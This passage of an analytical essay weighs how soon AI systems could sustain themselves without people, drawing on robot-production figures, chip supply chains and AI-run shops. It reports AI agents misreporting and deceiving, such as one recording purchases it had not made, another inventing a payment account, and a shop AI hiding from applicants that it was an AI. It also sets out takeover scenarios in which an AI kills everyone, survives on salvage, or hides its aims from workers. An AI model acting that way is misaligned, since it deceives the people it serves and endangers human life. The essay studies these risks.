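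The quality of the examples matters as well as their number. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) found in simulation that people could complete a task every time and still teach it badly. Small differences in their path, timing or angle of contact cut the robot's later success rate by 70 percentage points on average. In an experiment with 20 beginners, robots taught by trained demonstrators did 63 points better at handling blocks than those taught by untrained ones. So an AI that needed to learn from skilled workers might need them to be good teachers too. A worker who did not want to be replaced could do the job perfectly but in a way that was hard to learn from.

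### Work done on a computer

An AI can practise computer work much faster than physical work, and usually without breaking anything expensive. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often AI agents match or outperform human professionals on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

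Judging what a client will accept takes some tacit knowledge, so a sixteenfold rise in the score over 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines cannot acquire such judgement. The AI still fell short on nearly three-fifths of the projects, and the score alone does not show whether poor judgement or ordinary mistakes caused those failures.

Success also varies widely between kinds of computer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for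 users. Both kinds of work are done on computers at the same company, so a job is not easy to learn just because it is digital. OpenAI's staff also chose which tasks to hand over, and the agents might have done worse on the rest.

### Skill that can be copied and facts that cannot

A skill such as driving or fitting a connector is much the same everywhere, so once one machine has learned it, every similar machine can have a copy. But some knowledge applies only to one site on one day. *The Silicon Leash* gives the hypothetical example of a tool that runs slightly too hot in one bay of a chip factory, which the morning shift corrects by adjusting a setting. An AI could find out that the tool was running hot only from sensors or people in that factory, however well it had learned chipmaking elsewhere.

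Suppose a skill takes 1,000 hours to learn and 10,000 machines need it. Human operators would spend ten million hours learning it, because each has to learn it separately. An AI would spend 1,000 hours and copy the result. But if each machine also needs ten minutes of checking a day, that takes about 1,700 hours every day, whoever does it. Copying removes almost all of the learning time but doesn't reduce the checking, though sensors could do much of that automatically.

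Experiments in which robots pool what they learn support the first half of this. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that robots given ordinary training succeeded at charging a phone 16 per cent of the time. Learning from the combined experience of two robots raised this to 40 per cent, and of 16 robots, to 98 per cent. For assembling a stool, the combined experience of 32 robots raised success from 63 to 93 per cent. TSMC's engineers can't combine their experience like this, which is one reason the company has to keep flying them across the Pacific.

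A widely shared skill can also help an AI find out what is peculiar to one site. One of the Canadians Collins interviewed had looked at another laboratory's laser and seen that it worked because of a property of its transformer that people then thought unimportant. He knew where to look because of his experience with other lasers. An AI that had run thousands of factories might likewise know which measurements to take in the next one, although it could still miss a problem that none of the others had had.

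Most of the evidence that machines can acquire tacit knowledge concerns skills that can be copied, not knowledge of a particular situation. The Siemens researchers added their own lights and fixed the box and bin in place so that less would vary. Voigt and Haddadin gave their robots the location of each socket. A freelancer usually works from a client's brief, which supplies much of what is particular to the job. Driverless cars come closest to handling both kinds of knowledge, because their sensors detect what is on the road at that moment, but they also rely on maps the company made beforehand. No machine in these tests had to run a steelworks for a year and notice when something nobody was measuring had changed.

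Factories that use general-purpose robots still expect to need people to handle exceptions. *ROSA* (2026) describes this as a likely near-term arrangement, with the robots doing known tasks. The number of people needed would depend heavily on how reliable the robots were. GEN-1 takes about 12 seconds to fold a box. At that pace, a robot that failed once in a hundred times would fail three times an hour, and 1,000 of them would fail 3,000 times. If each failure took a minute to fix, that would occupy 50 people. At one failure in ten thousand, it would take half of one person's time. But the remaining failures would probably include the strangest ones, which offer the fewest examples to learn from.

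## How small a self-sustaining industry could be, and how soon

Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, robots and industry behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A population that needed even half of one person's time would not meet this definition.

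Cotra proposed this milestone partly because people now use the term "artificial general intelligence" so loosely that some think it already exists. Self-sufficiency also matters to the risk of extinction because, as Heninger argued, AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would soon stop running too. But Cotra noted that AIs might control the world while still relying on people for physical work, so a takeover could come well before self-sufficiency.

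To keep running, the AIs would have to maintain power stations, buildings and chips, using robots for the physical work. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them. Over longer periods they would also need substitutes for whatever ran out, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

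The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run every power station would not count as self-sufficient if people still ran them all by hand. Cotra doubts this will matter for long. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work, and she thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years.

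She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she described how this might happen. Probably in the early 2030s, AI would become better than the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. It could then use human labour to build robots, and perhaps within a year or two it would control enough of them to make its own chips, do repairs and gather raw materials.

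### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagreed by decades about when AI would become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

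Lee relied mainly on his experience reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Their maker has since grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere, although he knows of no technical breakthrough they lacked. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins held them back. He expects that even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, producing 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair will take another 10 to 20 years.

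Thin margins are less likely to hold back the automation of chipmaking. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so Cotra expects strong commercial pressure to automate the work that limits production. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable, but he isn't sure that physical labour limits their number. The limit might instead be a shortage of Taiwanese experts whose knowledge is hard to write down.

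They also disagreed about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra thinks they are not very useful mainly because their software is poor, in which case better AI would improve every existing robot. Lee thinks their bodies are poor too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal when cut. He imagined a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, which would make it commercially useless however good its software.

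Cotra's side has the better evidence on hands. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a prosthesis made of two rigid hooks on a cable, with no sense of touch. That suggests a good brain can do a lot even with crude hands. But the farmer's hooks are attached to a body that heals itself, so the example doesn't answer Lee's point about durability.

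Lee expects companies to keep combining specialised robots with people, because it is usually cheaper to bolt a robotic arm to the factory floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to buy a robot that can walk. Production could then grow enormously while people still did the last 1 per cent of the work. Lee would take rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, even fairly bad ones, as the main sign that he was wrong. Cotra would watch how much of the work machines of any shape took over in chip factories and power stations.

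### The people who would still be needed

Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. She suggests tracking how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. Another weaker milestone would be AIs no longer needing engineers, only people willing to do physical work while wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do.

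Lee thought this second arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people completely, though he hoped nobody would tolerate it. He rejected Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If production needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine when the robots get stuck.

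Industry would need more people if the work left to them were spread over many sites. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI production takes 40 million workers and machines take over 99 per cent of their hours. The remaining work would occupy 400,000 people full time. But if it is spread over 100,000 mines, substations and ports, and each site needs ten people to cover every shift and speciality, it takes a million people, who on average have work for only 40 per cent of their hours.

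The number of people an AI needs affects how a takeover might go. An AI that needs a million people in a hundred countries has to keep something like a society going. Cotra pointed out that once it needs only hundreds or thousands, it could get by with people it had coerced or who had chosen to help it.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she divided automation into stages according to what would happen if people stopped work. Output in farming and every other major industry would now fall to zero; tractors, for example, do not drive themselves to the fields. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines could produce something without people, however little. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, and that chip and power production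 will go through the same stages later.

To last, AIs running a chip industry would have to replace everything at least as fast as it failed. An industry that made one new chip for every ten that wore out would count as adequate by her definition, but the AIs running it would gradually disappear.

### The last few per cent

How close a production system comes to sustaining itself depends on its closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. According to its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the first factory would weigh about 100 tons, run on sunlight, dig up lunar soil and produce a second factory in about a year.

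The group thought the factory could reach a closure of 90 to 96 per cent, so each copy would need 4 to 10 tons of parts from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The group called these "vitamin parts" because animals also need small amounts of substances they cannot make.

Copying one factory takes only four tons of vitamin parts, but after ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and copying them all once more would take about 4,100 tons. If the shipments stopped, growth would stop when the stocks ran out. The existing factories would then start to fail as their bearings and electronics wore out, even though they could still make 96 per cent of what they needed.

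The last few per cent of imports are hard to eliminate because the equipment for making those parts itself contains parts the factory can't make. Suppose a 100-ton factory imports 4 tons of parts, and its designers add a 50-ton workshop that can make them all. If the enlarged factory still can't make a fifth of the workshop, each new copy of the factory needs 10 tons of imports instead of 4. Closure, the share of its own mass that the factory can make, falls from 96 to about 93 per cent. The workshop reduces imports only if less than 4 tons of it must be imported.

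In 2005 Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, began developing RepRap, a 3D printer intended to copy itself. By 2008 one printer had made the plastic parts for another. An early RepRap could print about half its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but its owner had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the machine by hand. Counting parts also overstates the printer's independence, because a plastic bracket and a circuit board each count as one part, although only the circuit board depends on the chip industry.

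In 2009 Thomas Thwaites, a British designer, set out to make an electric toaster from raw materials. He took apart a shop-bought toaster that had cost £3.94 and found more than 400 parts. He simplified the design until it needed only steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. After spending nine months and £1,187.54, he plugged his toaster into the mains, and it heated up for about five seconds before the element melted.

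Thomas Thwaites's attempt to build a toaster from raw materials is weak evidence of what a superintelligence with a workshop could do, because he was one man working alone. His shortcuts are more informative. He smelted iron in a microwave oven, melted down Canadian coins for their nickel and made the case from scrap plastic. Reusing what industry had already made was much easier for him than starting from ore and oil, and an AI that outlived humanity would have the whole planet's scrap to reuse.

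### Living on salvage

Byrnes based an argument on that inheritance in 2025, in an exchange with a critic who thought that takeover stories underestimate logistics. He imagined everybody dying at once and leaving behind a single AI, as clever as von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect another chip and another panel to run a second copy of the AI. They could also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and data centres contain vast numbers of them.

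The critic answered that power and upkeep would fail before the AI could build chips. Without people, the critic argued, the electricity grid would collapse within days and the AI would have no power after about two weeks. Byrnes replied that the AI in his scenario did not use the grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries and wire. The critic, who had missed this part of the scenario, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

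The critic's original point still holds for an AI that needs a data centre. Thousands of chips that have to work closely together need a lot of steady power, and two robots with a van full of solar panels could not supply it. Byrnes expects future AI to need far less computing than today's, so that one good chip could run something as capable as a person. The critic expected the first dangerous AIs to need much more than that. The salvage plan looks feasible if Byrnes is right, but an AI that needs as much computing as the critic expected would probably lose power within a month.

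Salvage would also give the AI a long but limited time to work. Byrnes thinks solar panels can last 30 years and well-kept GPUs can last for decades, while Heninger assumed that GPUs last five to seven years. If the AI collected ten million chips and half of the survivors failed every five years, it would have about 310,000 left after 25 years and about 10,000 after 50. It would need to be making new chips long before then.

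Byrnes accepted that this would take a long time, but argued that the AI could manage with a much simpler chip industry than ours, which people designed to be cheap rather than simple. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML makes. An electron beam can draw even finer patterns, and Byrnes said an electron-beam machine is far easier to build. It is too slow for mass production because it draws the pattern bit by bit instead of printing it all at once. An AI with no competitors could accept the slowness and fill enormous warehouses with millions of these machines.

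A rough calculation suggests that this isn't absurd. The time a beam takes to draw one layer of a chip is

time = (charge needed per unit of area × area exposed) ÷ beam current

Suppose the pattern covers 4 square centimetres, the coating on the silicon needs 100 millionths of a coulomb per square centimetre, and the beam carries 10 billionths of an amp. Each layer then takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. If a chip has 20 layers that need such fine drawing, one machine finishes a chip about every nine days and makes about 39 a year, so a million machines would make about 39 million. Very sharp beams tend to carry less current. With a tenth of the current, the million machines would make about four million chips a year, which is still the same order of magnitude as Nvidia's output of AI chips.

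The AI would first have to build the million machines, each with vacuum pumps, precise lenses and electronics. Electron beams would remove one of the hardest steps in chipmaking, but the AI would still have to do most of the others, which require very pure silicon, dozens of chemicals, and equipment to etch each layer and deposit the next. Byrnes's argument therefore makes it plausible that a clever and compact AI could eventually recover from killing everyone, but it doesn't give such an AI much reason to try when it could wait for people to automate the factories.

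### China's attempt to rebuild a supply chain

China is trying to do part of what Byrnes's AI would have to do. US export controls stop it from buying extreme ultraviolet machines, and the most advanced foreign chips and memory are hard for it to get, so it is trying to make all of these itself.

The best printing machines that Chinese chipmakers can legally buy use an older method called immersion deep ultraviolet, which shines light through a film of water. In July 2026, The Straits Times reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) that the company Shanghai Aishengna had started mass-producing immersion machines. James (2026), in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, reported a plan to deliver about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

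That was earlier than some people had expected. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), the AI Futures Project had forecast in June that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five a year is hardly a commercial scale, since ASML makes 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). The forecast could still be right, but that looks much less likely than it did.

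Chinese firms already do well at making machines that etch silicon and deposit thin layers on it. But *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that the immersion machines need. A Chinese prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine has yet to make a chip. In October the start-up Langdao Silex demonstrated a light source for such machines with an output of just over 15 watts, and 90 per cent of the light source's components came from China. *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the light source was three to five years from commercial use, and it is only one part of the machine.

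The effect on AI chips is large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best new chip has roughly half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022. In computing power, Huawei's output for the year is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

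The scarcest input is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked so that they can feed data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows that Huawei designed about half of them to use a slower kind of memory that a Chinese company can make in quantity. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and the rest use smuggled memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

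Satellite photographs provide a separate check. For Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much computing equipment was inside. Their estimate was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nearly all its chips are the same model. A teardown of that model found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, so even this campus probably contains many parts that China could not have made.

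Chinese companies have also used foreign chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

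China has over a billion people, a huge manufacturing industry and years of experience with machines bought from ASML, which still made about 16 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2026. If even China is several years behind, an AI with a few robots would presumably take far longer to build a modern chip industry. China's slow progress is good evidence against stories in which an AI does this in months.

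China's experience is weaker evidence that an AI could not survive. China is trying to catch up with a competitor that keeps improving, and its chips have to be good enough and cheap enough for customers to choose them. An AI that had outlived its competitors would only need chips that worked. By that standard China has already come a long way, because it can make processors and slower memory, and will soon be able to make some of its own printing machines. Huawei's slower memory is the sort of substitution Byrnes has in mind. But people did all of this work, and China could still import most of what it lacked. Its experience suggests that a large, skilled society can replace missing suppliers one at a time, but not that a small group of machines could replace them all at once.

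### How fast robots could multiply

An AI might not need a small industry if it could automate the one that exists. *The industrial explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, estimates how quickly that could happen. In its estimate, while AI is still directing human workers, those workers would become about twice as productive, firms would become about three times as well run, and the number of manual workers would double. Together, these changes would multiply physical output roughly tenfold within a few years, though the paper presents each figure as uncertain.

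For the stage after robots have replaced the workers, the paper measures progress by the robot doubling time, which is the time needed to double the number of robots and other machines that do physical work. It estimates that this would take about a year with today's physical technology and AI that can do all mental work.

Binder reached a similar figure with a different method. He took the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 402 industries, and assumed that robots and chips did all the work that people do now. He then used von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. Output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years when he allowed for construction time. The growth rate barely changed if robots and chips cost ten times as much as he assumed, because they are a small part of the economy's output. Without fossil fuels,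 the doubling time was closer to two years.

The economy grows so fast because it can reinvest almost everything. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and building many more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. If the factories could also produce the workers, this limit would disappear. Binder found that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

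Growth would be slower at first, because the necessary machines do not exist yet. In Binder's model, if the right AI appeared tomorrow, electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

These calculations estimate how fast a complete, automated industry could grow, but not how small it could be, because Binder's table includes all 402 industries. He also shows that growth would be fast even if some work proved impossible to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could leave the other 19 to machines, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This is a good answer to someone who expects slow growth, but it doesn't help an AI that wants to kill everyone, because production would stop with nobody left to do that one task. An economy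 could therefore go through most of an industrial explosion and still be far from self-sufficient.

Current robot production gives a better idea of the starting point. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how many robots of each kind companies made in 2025 and how fast production had been growing.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
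|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid robot production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 64,000 in 2026. Denain and Rivière do not trust this trend, because it started from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity rather than for work.

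Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. New robot factories take at least six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world makes enough of the right kinds for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030 production could clearly reach an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. They assumed that ordinary people would run the factories, and mostly left out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production later.

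Lee thought it would take 100 million robots or more to replace people. If companies made 10 million humanoids in 2031 and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million during 2034. If they started with 2 million, it would pass that number in 2036. Both dates are much closer to Cotra's forecast than to Lee's, but both depend on useful robots appearing by the end of 2027 and on none wearing out.

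If Lee is right to worry about repairs, these results could change a great deal. Binder calculates that a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in about six weeks of continuous work. A robot that broke down for good after one week would have saved only about $5,000, so nobody would buy it. An AI that had taken over could build such robots anyway, but building 80 million a year would keep only about 1.5 million working at any one time.

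## Whether people would supply an AI whose purpose they did not know

Until robots can do all the work, an AI needs people to mine, repair and deliver things for it. This would restrain a paperclip maximiser only if people might refuse, and Read's pencil story gives a reason to think they wouldn't. His graphite miner works for wages and need not know what the graphite is for. Strangers can cooperate this way without sharing aims, so they could also work for an AI whose aims would horrify them if they knew them.

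The economist Milton Friedman wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that nobody who buys bread knows whether a communist or a fascist grew the wheat, so people with unpopular opinions can still earn a living. The same anonymity protects buyers, whether their intentions are good or bad.

So the need for cooperation is a weak check on an AI that can pay for it. An AI that wanted a large share of the world's steel would push up the price it had to pay, but other people would learn little from the increase. In Hayek's example, users of tin adjust to a higher price without knowing why it rose. Hayek thought this was a strength of prices, but it is a weakness when people would want to stop whatever caused the rise.

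An AI would first have to get the money and then spend it sensibly. Since 2025, several AIs have tried to do both by running shops.

### AI shopkeepers

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic described the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and exchanged messages with customers. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, which Claudius did not know.

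Claudius lost money, most steeply when it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, although the six cans cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Staff talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and said it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

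The second phase used newer models and better tools, including records of each item's cost. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

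People could still fool both AIs. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the AIs were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded Claudius that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes happened because the models were trained to be helpful, and so behaved more like an obliging friend than a trader.

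By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, had told Lichtenberg (2026) that he doubted people could run the vending machine much better than AI did. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* also describes how journalists at Fortune tested another of the company's agents. The agent refused when they asked it to buy firearms and again when they showed it a forged letter of authority. But when dozens of requests arrived together, it recorded purchases it had not made and then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

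Andon Labs has also given AIs whole premises to run, with worse results. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm under Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona listed what the lease required, advertised for staff and hired two baristas. The café took just over $4,000 in its first two weeks, nearly a third of it from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months.

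Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that Mona also obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But by mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on set-up costs, and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. It had bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Business had not picked up by November, when Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

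Luna, an AI that runs a gift shop in San Francisco, started with $100,000. About five months after the shop opened, Luna had $60,000 left, and the shop's sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna was built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind Anthropic's best models, so a newer AI might do better.

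Wholesalers delivered, landlords accepted the tenancies and people applied for the jobs, so neither business failed because suppliers refused to deal with an AI. Customers held back because they didn't want much of what the shops sold. Customer demand therefore limits an AI that has to earn its money from the public, even if nobody knows what the AI is for. This limit would matter less to AIs like Karnofsky's, which could earn money by writing software or trading.

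### AI as an employer

Luna advertised its jobs on the website Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). It did not always tell them it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that doing so would confuse people and put off good applicants. Moneywise reported that one recruit was wary at first because of AI scams but took the job.

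An AI that pays people does not necessarily get everything it asks for. Luna was a lenient boss. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten its own attendance rules. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs' staff told it to look up the rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker. Another worker sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back room, because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

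The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 and lets AI agents hire people for jobs that must be done in person. By its own count, it had more than 500,000 registered workers when heise online's *Rent a human* described it. By July, more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

There are far fewer jobs than workers. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) reports a search on 31 May that found 981 listings, all but one of them on RentAHuman. That is about one listing for every 800 people who had signed up by July, though the search may have missed some. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. People also write some of the listings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks, of which 99 came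 through channels meant for software, and a person may have been behind some of those.

These figures are good evidence that many people are willing to sign up to work for an AI, though we can infer little from them about what people would do if the job were large or seemed sinister. But workers competing for so few tasks are in a weak position to question a buyer. YeckehZaare's study is about the demands buyers make of workers, who may have to reveal their identity or location to prove they did the job.

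### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a much larger case of people working towards an aim they did not know. In June 1944 it employed about 129,000 people, most of them in construction. Turnover was so high that more than half a million people worked on it in all. Life magazine estimated in 1945 that only a few dozen people in the United States had known the full meaning of the project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. Those numbers look too low given how many scientists worked on the bomb, but most of the workforce certainly did not know its purpose.

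General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many just out of high school, watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in the right range. They were separating uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and most of them learned this from the news after the bomb fell. The magnets in their machines contained more than 13,000 tonnes of silver, which the US Treasury had lent without knowing why the army wanted it. Congress supplied the money, though very few of its members knew what it was for. Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war spending, asked about one of the sites but dropped the matter at the Secretary of War's request. He received a full account only after he became president in April 1945.

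Keeping workers ignorant made some of the work slower and more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman visited Oak Ridge and recalled that people there did not know that too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction. The plant became safe only after he had explained some of the physics to them. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, he got permission to tell a group of young soldiers what their calculations were for. The group solved nine problems in the next three months, after solving only three in the previous nine months. They also found better ways to organise the work, so knowing the purpose may not explain the whole improvement. But people can't volunteer a useful fact if they don't know what it would be useful for. An AI that hid its aims from its workers would therefore lose some of their dispersed knowledge.

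The project was not kept completely secret. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. In 1942 another physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The army investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and other leaks. None of this stopped the project, nor did the few insiders who objected. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

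The Oak Ridge case shows that people will sometimes work without knowing the purpose, but not that they would do so for any employer. The workers there accepted the secrecy because they knew that their employer was their own government and that the work was for a war most of them supported. An unknown AI would not have that trust, although an AI that already ran a respected company or a government department might.

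### What sellers ask

In peacetime, sellers ask many questions, mostly about whether the buyer will pay and whom they can sue. A landlord wants a signature and a deposit, which was $13,000 for the Stockholm café. A supplier that gives credit wants evidence that the customer can repay it. Banks have to check who controls an account and what kind of business it serves, and cities require licences.

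Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease, and its staff still approve Luna's significant purchases. The company also legally employs the people Luna hires, so their wages and rights do not depend on Luna. JURIST notes that an agent on RentAHuman usually acts for a company or a developer. Because AIs still lack legal rights of their own, somebody has to be answerable for them. This accountability is probably a stronger check than sellers' curiosity, as long as the person who signs pays attention to what the AI does next.

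For some goods, the law makes sellers ask about purpose. American export controls on advanced chips depend partly on who will use the chips and for what. In the European Union, sellers of certain chemicals that could be used to make explosives must report suspicious orders. Such rules work best when few people have a good reason to buy the product, because an odd customer or quantity then stands out.

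A paperclip maximiser buying steel wire could honestly tell the seller what it was for, because making paperclips is a legitimate use of steel. Many businesses have a narrow target, and the AI's orders for its first thousand tons would look like those of a growing stationery firm. The AI is dangerous because no quantity would ever be enough and it would not care what happened to anyone else. A seller could not tell either of these things from an invoice. A government that tracked purchases across the whole industry might notice the AI's unlimited demand, but it would need other evidence of its indifference to others.

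### Hanania's doubts about intelligence

An AI trying to take over the world would eventually have to deal with governments as well as sellers. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), the political commentator Richard Hanania doubts that intelligence would help it much, though he calls himself a complete novice on AI and says his confidence is low.

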